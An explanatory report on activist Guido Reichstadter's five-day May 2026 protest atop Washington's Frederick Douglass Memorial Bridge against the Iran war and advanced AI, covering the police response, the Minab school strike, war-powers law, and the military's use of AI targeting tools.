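# Guido Reichstadter's May 2026 bridge protest in Washington against the Iran war and AI development

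## Who Guido Reichstadter is and what he was protesting

On the afternoon of Friday, May 1, 2026, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist and father of two, climbed an arch of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge over the Anacostia River in Washington, DC. He pitched a tent at the top, about 168 feet above the water, and stayed until the morning of Wednesday, May 6. He wanted the US to end its war on Iran, Americans to force President Donald Trump's administration from power by refusing to cooperate with it, and the world's governments to permanently ban the most advanced forms of artificial intelligence. Police closed lanes and negotiated with him, causing periodic traffic jams, according to the Associated Press in *Protester comes down from atop Washington bridge ending 5-day stand against AI* (2026). He announced on Tuesday that he would come down and expected to be arrested. The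 next day police charged him with crowding, obstructing or incommoding; unlawful entry; and failure to obey an officer.

### The demands and their vocabulary

TRT World's *Anti-war activist arrested after six days on top of 168’ bridge* (2026) reproduces a statement that Reichstadter published from the arch. In it, he called on the people of the United States to end the war and remove the "Trump regime" through "mass nonviolent direct action and non-cooperation." He also called on the world's governments to ban the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and on people everywhere to use nonviolent action to make their governments do so. He made no demands of Congress or the president about the war in the statement, but in an interview the next day, he told Fox News, in *DC bridge protester reveals reason behind his 24-hour occupation*, that he would like Congress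 to assert its constitutional authority over declarations of war.

Some news reports made his AI demand sound milder or narrower than it was. TRT World, which interviewed him on the arch, wrote that he wanted a "suspension" of AI development. FOX 5 DC's *Protester comes down from Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge after nearly a week* described a protest against the use of AI in warfare. In his written statement, he asks for a permanent ban and does not mention weapons, although he objected to military AI when interviewers raised it.

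The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, about nine weeks before Reichstadter climbed the bridge.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds it across nearly all of them. Definitions of AGI vary slightly. Morgan (2026), in an article for the magazine UnHerd about San Francisco's anti-AI activists, requires human-level ability only at "most" cognitive tasks. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco Calling for Stop to AI Development*, adds that such a system could act autonomously and pursue goals. Reichstadter speaks of systems with the full range of a human brain's cognitive capabilities.

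The other two terms describe methods. Nonviolent direct action means physically obstructing or exposing something without violence, instead of asking officials to act. Examples include sitting in an office doorway and occupying a bridge. Non-cooperation means collectively withdrawing the obedience, work and support a government depends on, as when workers strike or officials stop carrying out orders. One person can take direct action, but non-cooperation needs very large numbers. "One man on a bridge is relatively powerless," Reichstadter wrote in a post that Democracy Now!, an independent news program, read on air. He meant his climb as a call for non-cooperation.

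He had been making the same argument for years. During an earlier protest, in 2022, he dismissed demonstrations where people hold a sign for a couple of hours and go home. He wanted crowds to occupy the streets of the capital and other big cities and bring government and the economy to a peaceful halt. DCist (2022), a local news site, quoted him as saying that "this is what gives you a bargaining position." His model is the civil rights movement. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview he gave during a 2025 protest, he cited the Birmingham campaign of 1963, in which, by his figures, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren. He credited the campaign with changing the whole country's perception and leading directly to the introduction of the Civil Rights Act.

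### Early life, on his own account

Reporters, police and court documents confirm much of what Reichstadter did from 2022 onward. The evidence for earlier years is mostly his own account, given in interviews after he had become a public figure.

Reichstadter gave the fullest account of his background on Democracy Now! shortly after he left the bridge. The host, Amy Goodman, described his upbringing as conservative and evangelical Christian. Reichstadter accepted the description and said it was part of what led him to join the Marines right out of high school. At university he studied the history of American intervention abroad and turned against it. He thinks his upbringing made that easier too, because it had prepared him to say that something was wrong.

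Reichstadter says that in 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, he refused to train or deploy. He was then a Marine reservist in his early twenties. He says he told the Marines that they could let him go or send him to jail, "but you can't force me to do what's wrong." He said he went up on the bridge to tell the people of his own country the same thing. According to Democracy Now!'s introduction, he left the service after this refusal. He did not explain how the Marine Corps responded or what kind of discharge he received, and the program cites no service record.

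Reichstadter seems to have studied both math and physics, but the claim that he has master's degrees rests on his own description. TRT World gives him "a master's degree in math and physics." The progressive news site Common Dreams wrote that he "described himself" as having master's degrees in both subjects, and Fox News called him a former math and physics student. None of the three names a university or a year.

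He then worked as a jeweler in Florida. Zhou, who met him in 2025, called him a former jewelry business owner who had put a 20-year career on hold. Reichstadter told DCist in 2022 that he worked as a contractor and could adjust his schedule for protests. "Contractor" may describe how he was paid rather than a different trade.

### The 2022 climb

Reichstadter first climbed the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge on June 24, 2022, the day the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, its 1973 decision establishing a constitutional right to abortion. He was 42 and living in Miami. That April he had gone 14 days without food to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* (2025). He then turned to abortion rights. By his account, police had already arrested him once for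 attaching himself to the barricades around the Supreme Court, and he had slept outside the building in the days before the ruling.

He hung a long green banner on the arch and set off green smoke, borrowing the color from Latin America's abortion rights movement. He said he wanted Congress to protect abortion access under federal law, according to NBC Washington's *Pro-Abortion-Rights Protester Climbs Frederick Douglass Bridge in DC*. His only bottle of water rolled off the bridge soon after he got up. He spent much of the time streaming video to an audience that DCist put in the tens of thousands. One session lasted almost four hours and ranged from Latin American politics to the novels of Ursula K. Le Guin. He often talked about his daughter, who was 12, and asked viewers who loved their children why they were not in the streets.

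The protest shut down a bridge that usually carried up to 77,000 commuters a day. Abortion opponents mocked him online, and some people who may have shared his view of the ruling complained about the traffic. Others offered to bring him water, and a local activist recommended a lawyer.

Reports disagree about how long he stayed. DCist and Morgan both give 28 hours, Democracy Now! gives 24, and WUSA9's *Abortion-rights demonstrator who climbed Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge after Roe v. Wade* gives "more than 24 hours," which is compatible with 28. The reported clock times mostly support the longer figure. Dawson, who interviewed him for Insider while he was still on the arch, reports in *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court overturning Roe v. Wade* that he started up at 9:30 on Friday morning. WUSA9 reported that officials announced the bridge's reopening a few minutes before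 2 p.m. on Saturday, and a descent at about 1:30 would make 28 hours. But DCist also has him coming down in "mid-morning," which would make the stay about a day, and FOX 5 DC's *Demonstrator who scaled Frederick Douglass Bridge after Supreme Court overturns Roe v. Wade* puts the start at around 11 a.m., too late for a full 28 hours before the bridge reopened.

The starting time also matters to a second disagreement, over what prompted the climb. A draft of the Court's opinion leaked in early May 2022, more than seven weeks before the ruling. Washingtonian's *DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!* (2026) says that he climbed after the leak, while DCist and FOX 5 DC say that he climbed after the ruling. Dawson's article attributes the climb to his "very, very, very strong emotional reaction" to the ruling, but also reports that he heard the decision when he was already overlooking the city.

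His own posts from the arch date the protest to June 24, so Washingtonian's wording is true but could mislead readers into thinking he protested in May. The time he went up is uncertain by about an hour. If Dawson's 9:30 is right, he went up expecting the ruling, after weeks in which, he said, the leaked draft had made him wake up "gasping for air." If the later times are right, he went up in response to it. Either way, the public saw a protest about the ruling.

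It is also not entirely clear why he came down. Reichstadter told Washingtonian in 2026 that local community leaders, whom the article does not name, had persuaded him after warning him that he had "really fucked up the traffic." DCist's detailed report, written two days after the descent, does not mention them. It describes a last livestream in which he quoted Frederick Douglass's line "Power concedes nothing without a demand." The two accounts can both be true. He had told FOX 5 DC at the start that he was ready to stay for several days, but more than a day in the summer sun without water could have changed his mind even without the community leaders.

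Police arrested him at the bottom. He later pleaded guilty to unlawful entry and received a suspended sentence. The city's transportation department told DCist it was planning permanent security improvements at the bridge. Reichstadter had said the climb took him only about 15 minutes and that any reasonably fit person could do it.

### From abortion rights to AI

When Reichstadter came down from the arch in 2022, he promised to build an organization for disruptive, illegal and nonviolent protest on behalf of abortion rights. Within two years he was organizing against AI instead. He presents this as the return of an old worry. He told Democracy Now! that he first heard about the possibility of AGI some 25 years ago, when everyone thought it might be hundreds of years away. Morgan likewise traces his concern to college. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 convinced Reichstadter that AGI could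 arrive much sooner.

He moved to San Francisco in 2024, in his words "to begin social mobilization" on the issue, and Morgan gives the same year. Zhou dates the move to 2022, but this is hard to reconcile with news reports from that June, which described him as a Miami resident, and with the release of ChatGPT that November. In San Francisco he co-founded Stop AI, a group that uses nonviolent direct action to seek a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence. He left the group in August 2025 and the next month began a 30-day hunger strike outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic.

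Two common descriptions of Reichstadter in coverage of the 2026 protest need adjusting. Democracy Now! introduced him as the founder of Stop AI. He was one of its founders, but he had left the group nine months before the protest and, according to Morgan, was acting independently. The Associated Press called him a "Florida-based activist," although he had spent most of the previous two years organizing in California.

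He has said that he gave up a lot to make the move. "That's why I quit my job, that's why I quit my career," he told Fox News from the arch, referring to the danger he sees in AI. He said that he had been married and had a career, and that he did not know whether his two children would get the chance to do the same. In the same interview, he said the end point of AI development was a greater threat than either the war or a nuclear-armed Iran.

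Concern about AI also brought him to Washington. Shortly before the climb, he attended an event on Capitol Hill where Senator Bernie Sanders discussed the "existential threat" from AI and the need to cooperate with China on it. Reichstadter thought it was great that Sanders held the discussion, but he told Democracy Now! that an emergency required "more than talks."

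## The climb, the five days on the arch and the police response

### The ascent on Friday

Reichstadter started up the arch shortly before 2 p.m. on Friday, May 1, according to a news report that the Nuclear Resister, an antiwar newsletter, reprinted together with TRT World's article. Other outlets' reports are consistent with that time. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he posted his demands on X roughly 90 minutes after getting onto the arch. *South Capitol Street reopens; ‘barricade situation’ remains* (2026), from the local radio station WTOP, cites a post from him about being on top of the bridge at around 3:30 p.m.

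Fox News instead wrote that he climbed on "Friday night," and its report after his arrest, *Anti-war protester hauled down from 168-foot DC bridge after 6-day stunt* (Koch, 2026), repeated the claim. The traffic reports rule this out, because the closure disrupted the afternoon rush hour and police had begun to reopen lanes by evening.

He took off his shoes and socks on the way up to get a better grip. "It technically wasn't very difficult," he told Washingtonian later that month. At the top he strapped down a small tent and unfurled a long black banner with nothing written on it, which he later said represented "shame and grief." Under a brown sweater he wore a T-shirt that read "END WAR" according to one report and "NO WAR" according to another.

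Marideth Sandler, who lives near the bridge, told WTOP that she first noticed fire engines stopping traffic, then saw the black banner and police boats on the river below. She used a long camera lens to look at something odd next to one of the bridge's lights and saw that it was a man.

Reichstadter gave Al Jazeera a video interview that day. He spent his first night in the tent while fireworks from a baseball game at nearby Nationals Park went off overhead.

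### How much he had planned

Reichstadter told Washingtonian that he had not planned the climb and described it as an emotional reaction to the Sanders event on AI. But on Saturday he told Fox News that he had known he was going to do something "from the very first day of the bombing of Iran," nine weeks earlier. In a phone interview on Monday evening, he again traced the decision to the first day of the war, when he saw the news that an airstrike had hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran.

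Reichstadter brought a tent, a banner, food in a backpack, water and a phone charger. According to a report reprinted alongside TRT World's, he spoke to the journalist Ford Fischer before the climb to explain his motives and goals.

These accounts are consistent if he decided in February to do something and chose the bridge only much later. He told Fox News that he works "as the spirit moves me" on protests of this kind. He needed little preparation because he had climbed the same bridge four years earlier and found it easy.

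His supplies also suggest, though not strongly, that he decided late or expected a short stay. On Saturday he said he would stay "until the war is ended," but by then he had eaten all his food, and his water lasted only two or three days. He could carry only so much, however, and having fasted for 30 days the year before, he might not have thought of food as a limit. "Unpremeditated" plausibly describes when he chose the bridge, but it is misleading if it suggests that he climbed on impulse, since he arrived with a tent and a banner. None of the reports establishes when he packed them.

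### Saturday to Tuesday

On Saturday morning Reichstadter posted a photo of the sunrise from the arch. The Metropolitan Police Department (MPD), Washington's city police, posted at 9:17 a.m. that he was still there and that officers were trying to negotiate with him.

He had brought dried cranberries, pretzels and Chex Mix, and ran out of food that morning. He used trash bags and empty water bottles as a toilet. The nights were cold, and he told Washingtonian that he used the tent as a sleeping bag and did not sleep much. Over the following days he sat through rain and winds of nearly 20 miles per hour.

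His plans for leaving changed almost daily. On Sunday morning, FOX 5 DC's *Frederick Douglass Bridge standoff enters Day 3 prompting traffic warnings* reported that he intended to stay until his demands were met, including a global ban on AI. By that evening he had written on X that his purpose had been "to fulfill my duty to the truth" and that he would come down soon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Protester who has been on Frederick Douglass bridge for four days* (2026).

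On Monday he spoke by phone with a WTOP reporter and supporters from the antiwar group CodePink. *Florida man says he may stay on DC's Frederick Douglass Bridge* (Small, 2026) reports that he told them he had considered climbing down that day. He changed his mind after finding a way to charge his phone. "I've got the stamina to stay up here a bit longer," he said, and he estimated one more day. Common Dreams reported both that he planned to leave on Tuesday afternoon and that he might stay for "possibly another day or two." Early on Tuesday he told the TV station WUSA that he would spend another night on the arch, and The Washington Times reported that plan the same day.

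Reichstadter, who had no food or water, decided how long to stay by his phone battery, because the phone was how he reached almost everyone. He used it to post photos and statements and to give interviews to Fox News on Saturday, WTOP on Monday and TRT World on Tuesday, among others. He had done the same in 2022. On his second day on the arch that year, DCist reported, he posted that he was free to leave whenever he liked but was staying because he still had battery power and "more to do up here." None of the 2026 reports explains how he revived the phone. FOX 5 DC mentions that he had a charger, and Fischer wrote only that he "managed to get something working."

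Reports disagree about when Reichstadter's water ran out. He wrote in a post on Tuesday night that it had run out on Sunday, but The Washington Times says Monday and Common Dreams says Monday afternoon. He told supporters and WTOP on Monday that he had none left, which fits either date, and some reporters may have mistaken the day he mentioned it for the day it happened. His own post is the most direct evidence, although he wrote it two days after the date he gave.

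He went at least 57 hours without water from his own supply if it ran out on Sunday, or a little over 40 if it ran out on Monday afternoon. No report mentions anyone sending him more or says whether he collected any rain.

In the same Tuesday post, he wrote that he was "heading down in the morning," that he expected to go to jail for a while, and that he would hand his account over to someone else.

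### The descent on Wednesday

Heavy rain and strong wind hit the bridge on the morning of Wednesday, May 6. Reichstadter told Washingtonian that the weather forced him down earlier than he had planned. He had announced the night before that he would leave that morning, so the weather can explain only the hour he came down. He had been trying to stay on the bridge for an interview with Amy Goodman of Democracy Now!, but the wind was too loud for usable audio.

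Police closed the whole bridge shortly after 9 a.m. Reichstadter packed his belongings and came partway down by himself. FOX 5 DC reported that he appeared to use a passage inside the bridge. Firefighters raised the basket of a fire truck to meet him, and he stepped in. A photograph published with TRT World's article shows helmeted tactical officers detaining him on the raised platform. WTOP reported in *Florida man faces charges after ending multiday protest* that, from the video, they appeared to restrain his hands. The fire department released its own footage of the arrest the same day, and Reuters distributed it as *Released video shows arrest of Washington bridge protester*.

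The reported times of his descent differ by minutes. FOX 5 DC reports that he started down at around 9 a.m., while WTOP reports that he left his perch just before 9:30. 97.1 The River's *Protester comes down from DC bridge after 6 days* reports that he was on the ground and in custody by 9:30. The Washington Times cites a police alert that the protest was over by about 9:33. These times can all be roughly right if the earliest refers to when he began packing or moving and the latest to when police sent their alert.

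An ambulance took Reichstadter to a hospital for a checkup. A fire department spokesman told WTOP that he did not appear injured, though Reichstadter said police were immediately concerned about his physical condition. He spent the following day in jail, where he accepted as many bologna sandwiches as the officers would give him.

He had been on the bridge for about 115 hours, roughly four times as long as in 2022. That is slightly less than five full days, but it included five nights and parts of six calendar dates, which is why some reports say "five days" and others "six days." The Associated Press used "five days" in its article and "6-day protest" in its photo captions.

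### What police meant by a "barricade situation"

From Friday to Wednesday, the MPD called the protest a "barricade situation." The term refers to the person police are trying to reach, not to the physical barricades they put up to close the road. *Barricaded Individuals*, a guide from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, defines such a person as someone who has taken a position that police cannot immediately get to, usually in a structure or vehicle, and who refuses orders to come out. Reichstadter fit that definition reasonably well.

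The Metropolitan Police Department's standing instructions to officers include General Order 805.05, "Barricade/Hostage Situations and Other Unusual Incidents," dated February 15, 2011. The department defines a barricade situation as one in which a person resists arrest by taking refuge and threatening deadly force, according to *Northeast DC Block Locked Down in Providence Street Barricade Drama* (2026), a report by the local news site Hoodline on an unrelated standoff that March.

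If that summary is complete, the label did not fit the bridge protest. None of the coverage describes Reichstadter threatening anyone. But the order's title also includes "other unusual incidents," and MPD officers have declared barricades in very different circumstances.

In December 2024, for example, officers found burglary suspects still inside an apartment near the Navy Yard, "declared a barricade" and asked for the Emergency Response Team, the department's tactical unit, according to the Metropolitan Police Department's *Navy Yard Barricade Ends with Multiple Arrests* (2024). A captain also declared a barricade in February 2010, after officers went to a man's apartment, could not reach him by phone and reported a smell of gas, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Corrigan v. District of Columbia* (2015). The Emergency Response Team was paged at about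 12:45 a.m. The man said in a court filing that he had not answered because he was asleep.

In each case the declaration brought in the tactical team. The label therefore reflects which officers police called more than what the person had done, and it is not evidence that Reichstadter was armed or violent.

### Why police waited

The team that responds to a barricade includes negotiators as well as tactical officers. Police Magazine's *Talking Him Down*, an undated feature about the MPD's crisis negotiators, describes one callout. A man had fired at an officer and fled into an apartment. Patrol officers surrounded the building, and their sergeant requested the Emergency Response Team. Tactical officers then took over the inner perimeter while patrol officers held the outer one. The negotiators gathered information about the man from police records, family and friends before trying to talk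 to him. They got him to surrender in just under three hours.

The feature is old, and its details may no longer apply, but the police followed a similar sequence on the bridge:

1. Officers arrived soon after videos of the climb began to circulate online. They closed the bridge in both directions.
2. Police boats took up positions on the river, and a fire department team trained in high-angle rescue, meaning rescue from heights and steep structures, joined the officers at the bridge.
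3. Negotiators began trying to talk Reichstadter down, at times through a megaphone or loudspeaker.
4. Police reopened some of the lanes on Friday evening while the negotiators kept trying. On Sunday, negotiators and rescue crews were still on standby below the arch.
5. When he decided to leave, firefighters and tactical officers went up to meet him.

The boats were probably a precaution against a fall. The Metropolitan Police Department's harbor unit has divers who respond to people in the water and to suicidal people on bridges, according to the department's *Special Operations Division* page. None of the coverage describes Reichstadter as suicidal.

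The negotiators had less leverage than their colleagues in the apartment case, where the phone company gave police control of the man's line so that he could talk only to them. Reichstadter kept his phone and could talk to anyone. When CodePink's co-founder Medea Benjamin called him on Monday to praise what he was doing, police were urging him over a loudspeaker to come down. The negotiators also had little to offer him, since police could not end the war or ban AI.

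In the statements the press reported, the MPD did not explain why it waited instead of sending officers up to seize him. Its rules may be part of the reason. The MPD's *Use of Force* (2023), which has since been updated, tells officers to exercise "the utmost restraint" and to use only force proportional to the threat. Reichstadter posed little threat to anyone but himself, while a struggle 168 feet above the river could have killed him or an officer. Police could also expect that waiting would make him more likely to come down, as he soon ran out of food and then water.

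Waiting was risky too, because a tired and dehydrated man might have fallen, especially in wind and rain. It also kept negotiators and a specialized rescue team occupied for most of a week. The cost is unknown because the MPD declined to give Koch the total or describe the resources it had used.

Reichstadter came down without a struggle and apparently unhurt. It is less clear whether the negotiators helped bring this about. In his own accounts he mentions the lack of water and the weather, and does not say that anything the police told him made a difference.

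### The effect on traffic

The disruption was worst on the first day, Friday, when police closed South Capitol Street, which crosses the bridge, in both directions for several hours. The closure delayed afternoon rush-hour traffic and people driving to the Nationals game. The Washington Times reported that police reopened all three outbound lanes and one inbound lane that evening. According to a report reprinted with TRT World's, police also closed the bridge in both directions at times overnight.

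| Period | Outbound lanes | Inbound lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Closed | Closed |
| Friday evening to Monday morning | All three open, apart from some overnight closures | One of three open |
| Later on Monday to Wednesday morning | All open | All open |
| Wednesday, for about 30 minutes from 9:10 a.m. | Closed | Closed |

Reports from Monday conflict about which lanes were open. Small wrote that the street "fully reopened" after 10 a.m., but went on to say that only one inbound lane was open. The Washington Examiner's story that morning began by saying that one lane was closed each way, but further down reported that police were blocking two inbound lanes and none outbound. The Washington Times cites a police statement from Monday that all lanes were open. Most likely, police reopened the last two inbound lanes during the day and some of the stories mixed old and new information.

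Drivers into the city had one lane instead of three for about two and a half days, including at least part of Monday's rush hour. All lanes were then open for most of the next two days. The Washington Examiner's *Frederick Douglass bridge protester climbs down after five days in the sky* (2026) reports that police confirmed this again on Tuesday evening, when negotiators were still trying to persuade Reichstadter to come down. Police were still keeping pedestrians off the bridge on Monday, when cars could cross in both directions.

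The 2022 protest was much shorter, but it shut down all traffic on the bridge. In 2026, police reopened lanes on the first evening, which made a long standoff easier for the public to tolerate and may also have made it easier for Reichstadter to stay. He has said that complaints about traffic helped persuade him to come down in 2022.

After Reichstadter's first climb, the city's transportation department planned safety measures to make another climb harder, but it never installed them. On the day he climbed the bridge again, a spokesman told WTOP that the department "couldn't find anything safe that wouldn't create issues for the bridge."

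## The demand to end the Iran war, and the military's use of AI in it

Reichstadter's case against the war started with the killing of schoolchildren. "I woke up on February 28th," he told Al Jazeera from the arch, and found that hundreds of them "had been blown apart." In a video quoted by Common Dreams, he accused the US government of "acts of mass murder in my name" and said he refused to be complicit. He called the war illegal and said Congress was not doing its job. After he came down, he linked the war to his warnings about AI.

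### The school in Minab

He was talking about the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southeastern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the strike in detail. The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. The building once belonged to the base, but Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families.

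Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning, a Saturday and a school day in Iran. Staff in Minab decided to send the children home and started phoning parents. One father who lived nearby collected his 10-year-old son and offered a ride to two younger relatives, who told him their father was on the way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

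Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, which made the death toll hard to check. Most early figures came from Iranian officials, but a representative of the Iranian teachers' union, citing contacts in Minab, told Time on March 1 that at least 108 children had died. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks recent conflicts, then used public information to identify 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission later published the same two figures, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Because the figures match, the mission may have relied on Airwars' work.

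| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168 | No separate figure |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

Some American writers give death tolls above the Airwars range. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives at least 175, and *Veterans Rally At Capitol; Urge Iran War End* (Zangas, 2026) gives 187. Reichstadter's figure of "hundreds" of children is also too high. The strike probably killed a little over 120 children, which still makes it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

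### Who struck the school, and why

Almost all the evidence points to the United States as responsible for the strike on the school. An Iranian news agency released video of a cruise missile hitting the Guard base while smoke was already rising from what appeared to be the school. The investigative group Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and The Intercept (2026) noted that no other party to the war was using Tomahawks. By March 11, seven weeks before Reichstadter climbed the bridge, a preliminary military assessment had found the US at fault, according to an unnamed official cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR story carried by Wyoming Public Media.

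President Trump has never accepted this. He first blamed Iran, and in late June he said that he had not read the Pentagon's report and that "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who is running the war as head of US Central Command, came closer to admitting it. Shalev reports that Cooper conceded on May 19 that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

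Investigators traced the error to old information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes the Los Angeles Times's reconstruction of how it happened. The US had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

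CNN reported in July that users of intelligence systems had ignored the systems' warnings that the information on the target was out of date. If so, the military could have caught the mistake even without the analyst's note.

Staff cuts may have contributed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made deep cuts to a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, ending its work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that colleagues already knew the list was outdated. A fully staffed office might still have missed the school, since the analyst's note had gone unread since 2019, under more than one administration.

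### Whether it was murder

"Mass murder" implies that the US meant to kill civilians, which the UN mission's report, published on September 17, does not conclude. In a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission says it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack." The mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. It concluded that US forces aimed at the school building and acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

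The finding is therefore that people fired at a building without adequately checking what it was. That is a serious accusation, but it differs from saying they knew they were killing schoolchildren. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

The same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity for its deadly crackdown on protesters, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Reichstadter told Fox News that he had no illusions about Iran's autocratic regime, which he said had "committed atrocities on its own people."

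As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry. Hegseth said in June that it would come out "when the appropriate time is right." By contrast, after a US missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took responsibility and gave details within a month. Members of Congress demanded the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Amnesty International USA reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings.

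### The 60-day clock

Reichstadter's statement from the arch calls the war illegal without naming a law. In his Fox News interview, he appealed to Congress's constitutional war powers and said Congress should "grow a spine and do its job." When Fox asked whether he would still protest if Congress approved the war, he replied it "absolutely depends on the particulars." His objection was mainly moral, and a vote in favor might not have satisfied him.

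Opponents of the war in Congress relied on the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law passed in response to the Vietnam War. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must stop using those forces 60 days after the report is submitted or due, whichever comes first, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

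The bombing began on February 28, so the report was due by March 2. The deadline 60 days later fell on May 1, the day of the climb. Common Dreams noted the coincidence, but Reichstadter did not mention the deadline in his statement. Other groups were demonstrating in Washington that day for May Day, and he did not claim to be part of their protests.

The administration let the date pass without ending the operation or getting Congress's approval. The fighting had slowed by then. Ten days earlier, the two sides had extended a ceasefire indefinitely, while the US kept up a naval blockade of Iranian ports, according to *At a veteran-led protest on Capitol Hill, grief and dismay reverberate* (Kim, 2026).

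A president can argue that a ceasefire ends "hostilities" because the War Powers Resolution doesn't define the term. In 2011 the Obama administration relied on that lack of a definition to justify continuing air operations over Libya beyond 60 days. The argument is weaker for a blockade, which depends on the threat of force against ships, and it weakened further when the US and Iran resumed strikes on each other.

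Democrats in both chambers had already forced votes on several resolutions to end the war, but Republican majorities defeated them all. A Fox News headline gave Republican Representative Brian Mast's view of the Democrats: "they want to wave a white flag." The president would probably have vetoed even a successful resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. These obstacles help explain why Reichstadter put his hopes in mass non-cooperation.

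Some critics think the 60 days are irrelevant. Zangas reports that Fred Wellman, a Democrat elected to the House in November, said the law is "not a 60-day conduct-a-war coupon." The law's statement of policy supports his view. It allows a president to send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, with specific authorization, or in response to an attack on the United States or its forces. By that standard, the war was unlawful from the first day unless the administration could show such an attack.

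Presidents of both parties have rejected such a narrow reading and ordered strikes without asking Congress, and courts have usually declined to intervene. Reichstadter's claim that the war is illegal is a strong position on a question that no court has settled.

### The administration's reasons, and what Americans thought

The White House justified the war mainly by citing the danger of an Iranian nuclear weapon. Its spokesperson Anna Kelly told NPR in April that Trump had acted so that Iran "could never harm our homeland, our troops, or our allies again." She said removing Iran's nuclear threat would make the whole world safer. Supporters could also point to Iran's funding of Hezbollah and Palestinian armed groups. The State Department has listed Iran as a state sponsor of terrorism since 1984.

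Reichstadter conceded to Fox News that a nuclear-armed Iran would be a threat to the world. But he did not think the US or any other country should have nuclear weapons either, and he saw no big difference between Iran and a more stable country having them. He had seen nothing to suggest that Iran's leaders were more willing than others to destroy the world.

Universal disarmament does not address the administration's immediate problem of keeping Iran from getting a bomb. A stronger reply would have been that the war was a poor way to do that, because the United States and Iran had been negotiating over Iran's nuclear program in February until the bombing began.

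Kevin Benderman, an Army veteran, told NPR that the warnings about an Iranian bomb reminded him of the 2003 claims about Iraq's weapons. Benderman served one tour in Iraq, refused a second on moral grounds, and was sentenced to 15 months in prison.

Most Americans were against the war by the time of the protest. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from April 15 to 20, 60% disapproved of the strikes on Iran, and 51% said the military action had not been worth it. Reichstadter's claim that "many millions" rejected the war was, if anything, an understatement, since 60% of American adults is more than 150 million people. He was asking people to go on strike or disobey to end the war, and the poll did not measure how many opponents of the strikes on Iran would do so.

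Opinion seems to have moved further in his direction since then. O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in Newsweek on November 26, that domestic support for the war "continues to plunge." Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the November 3 midterm elections.

### How he connected the war with AI

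In his first post from the bridge, Reichstadter listed the war, the Trump administration and AI as three separate matters. Democracy Now! asked him how they were connected with 30 seconds left in its interview. He said AI was already "a weapon of war" and a tool with which a "fascist movement" could "surveil and control the society," making wars easier to wage and harder to resist. He expected the danger to grow as the systems improved. He had also told Fox News that the race for advanced AI could provoke a nuclear power to attack.

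The claim that the US used AI as a weapon of war in Iran is well supported. Pentagon officials have publicly described using it there, with some pride.

The main system used in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have computers sort through drone footage. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies possible targets, works out which unit is best placed to strike each one, and suggests weapons and a line of attack. After a strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

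In late 2024 the military added Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, to its Maven system. Commanders could then ask for a list, ranked by importance, of a particular kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

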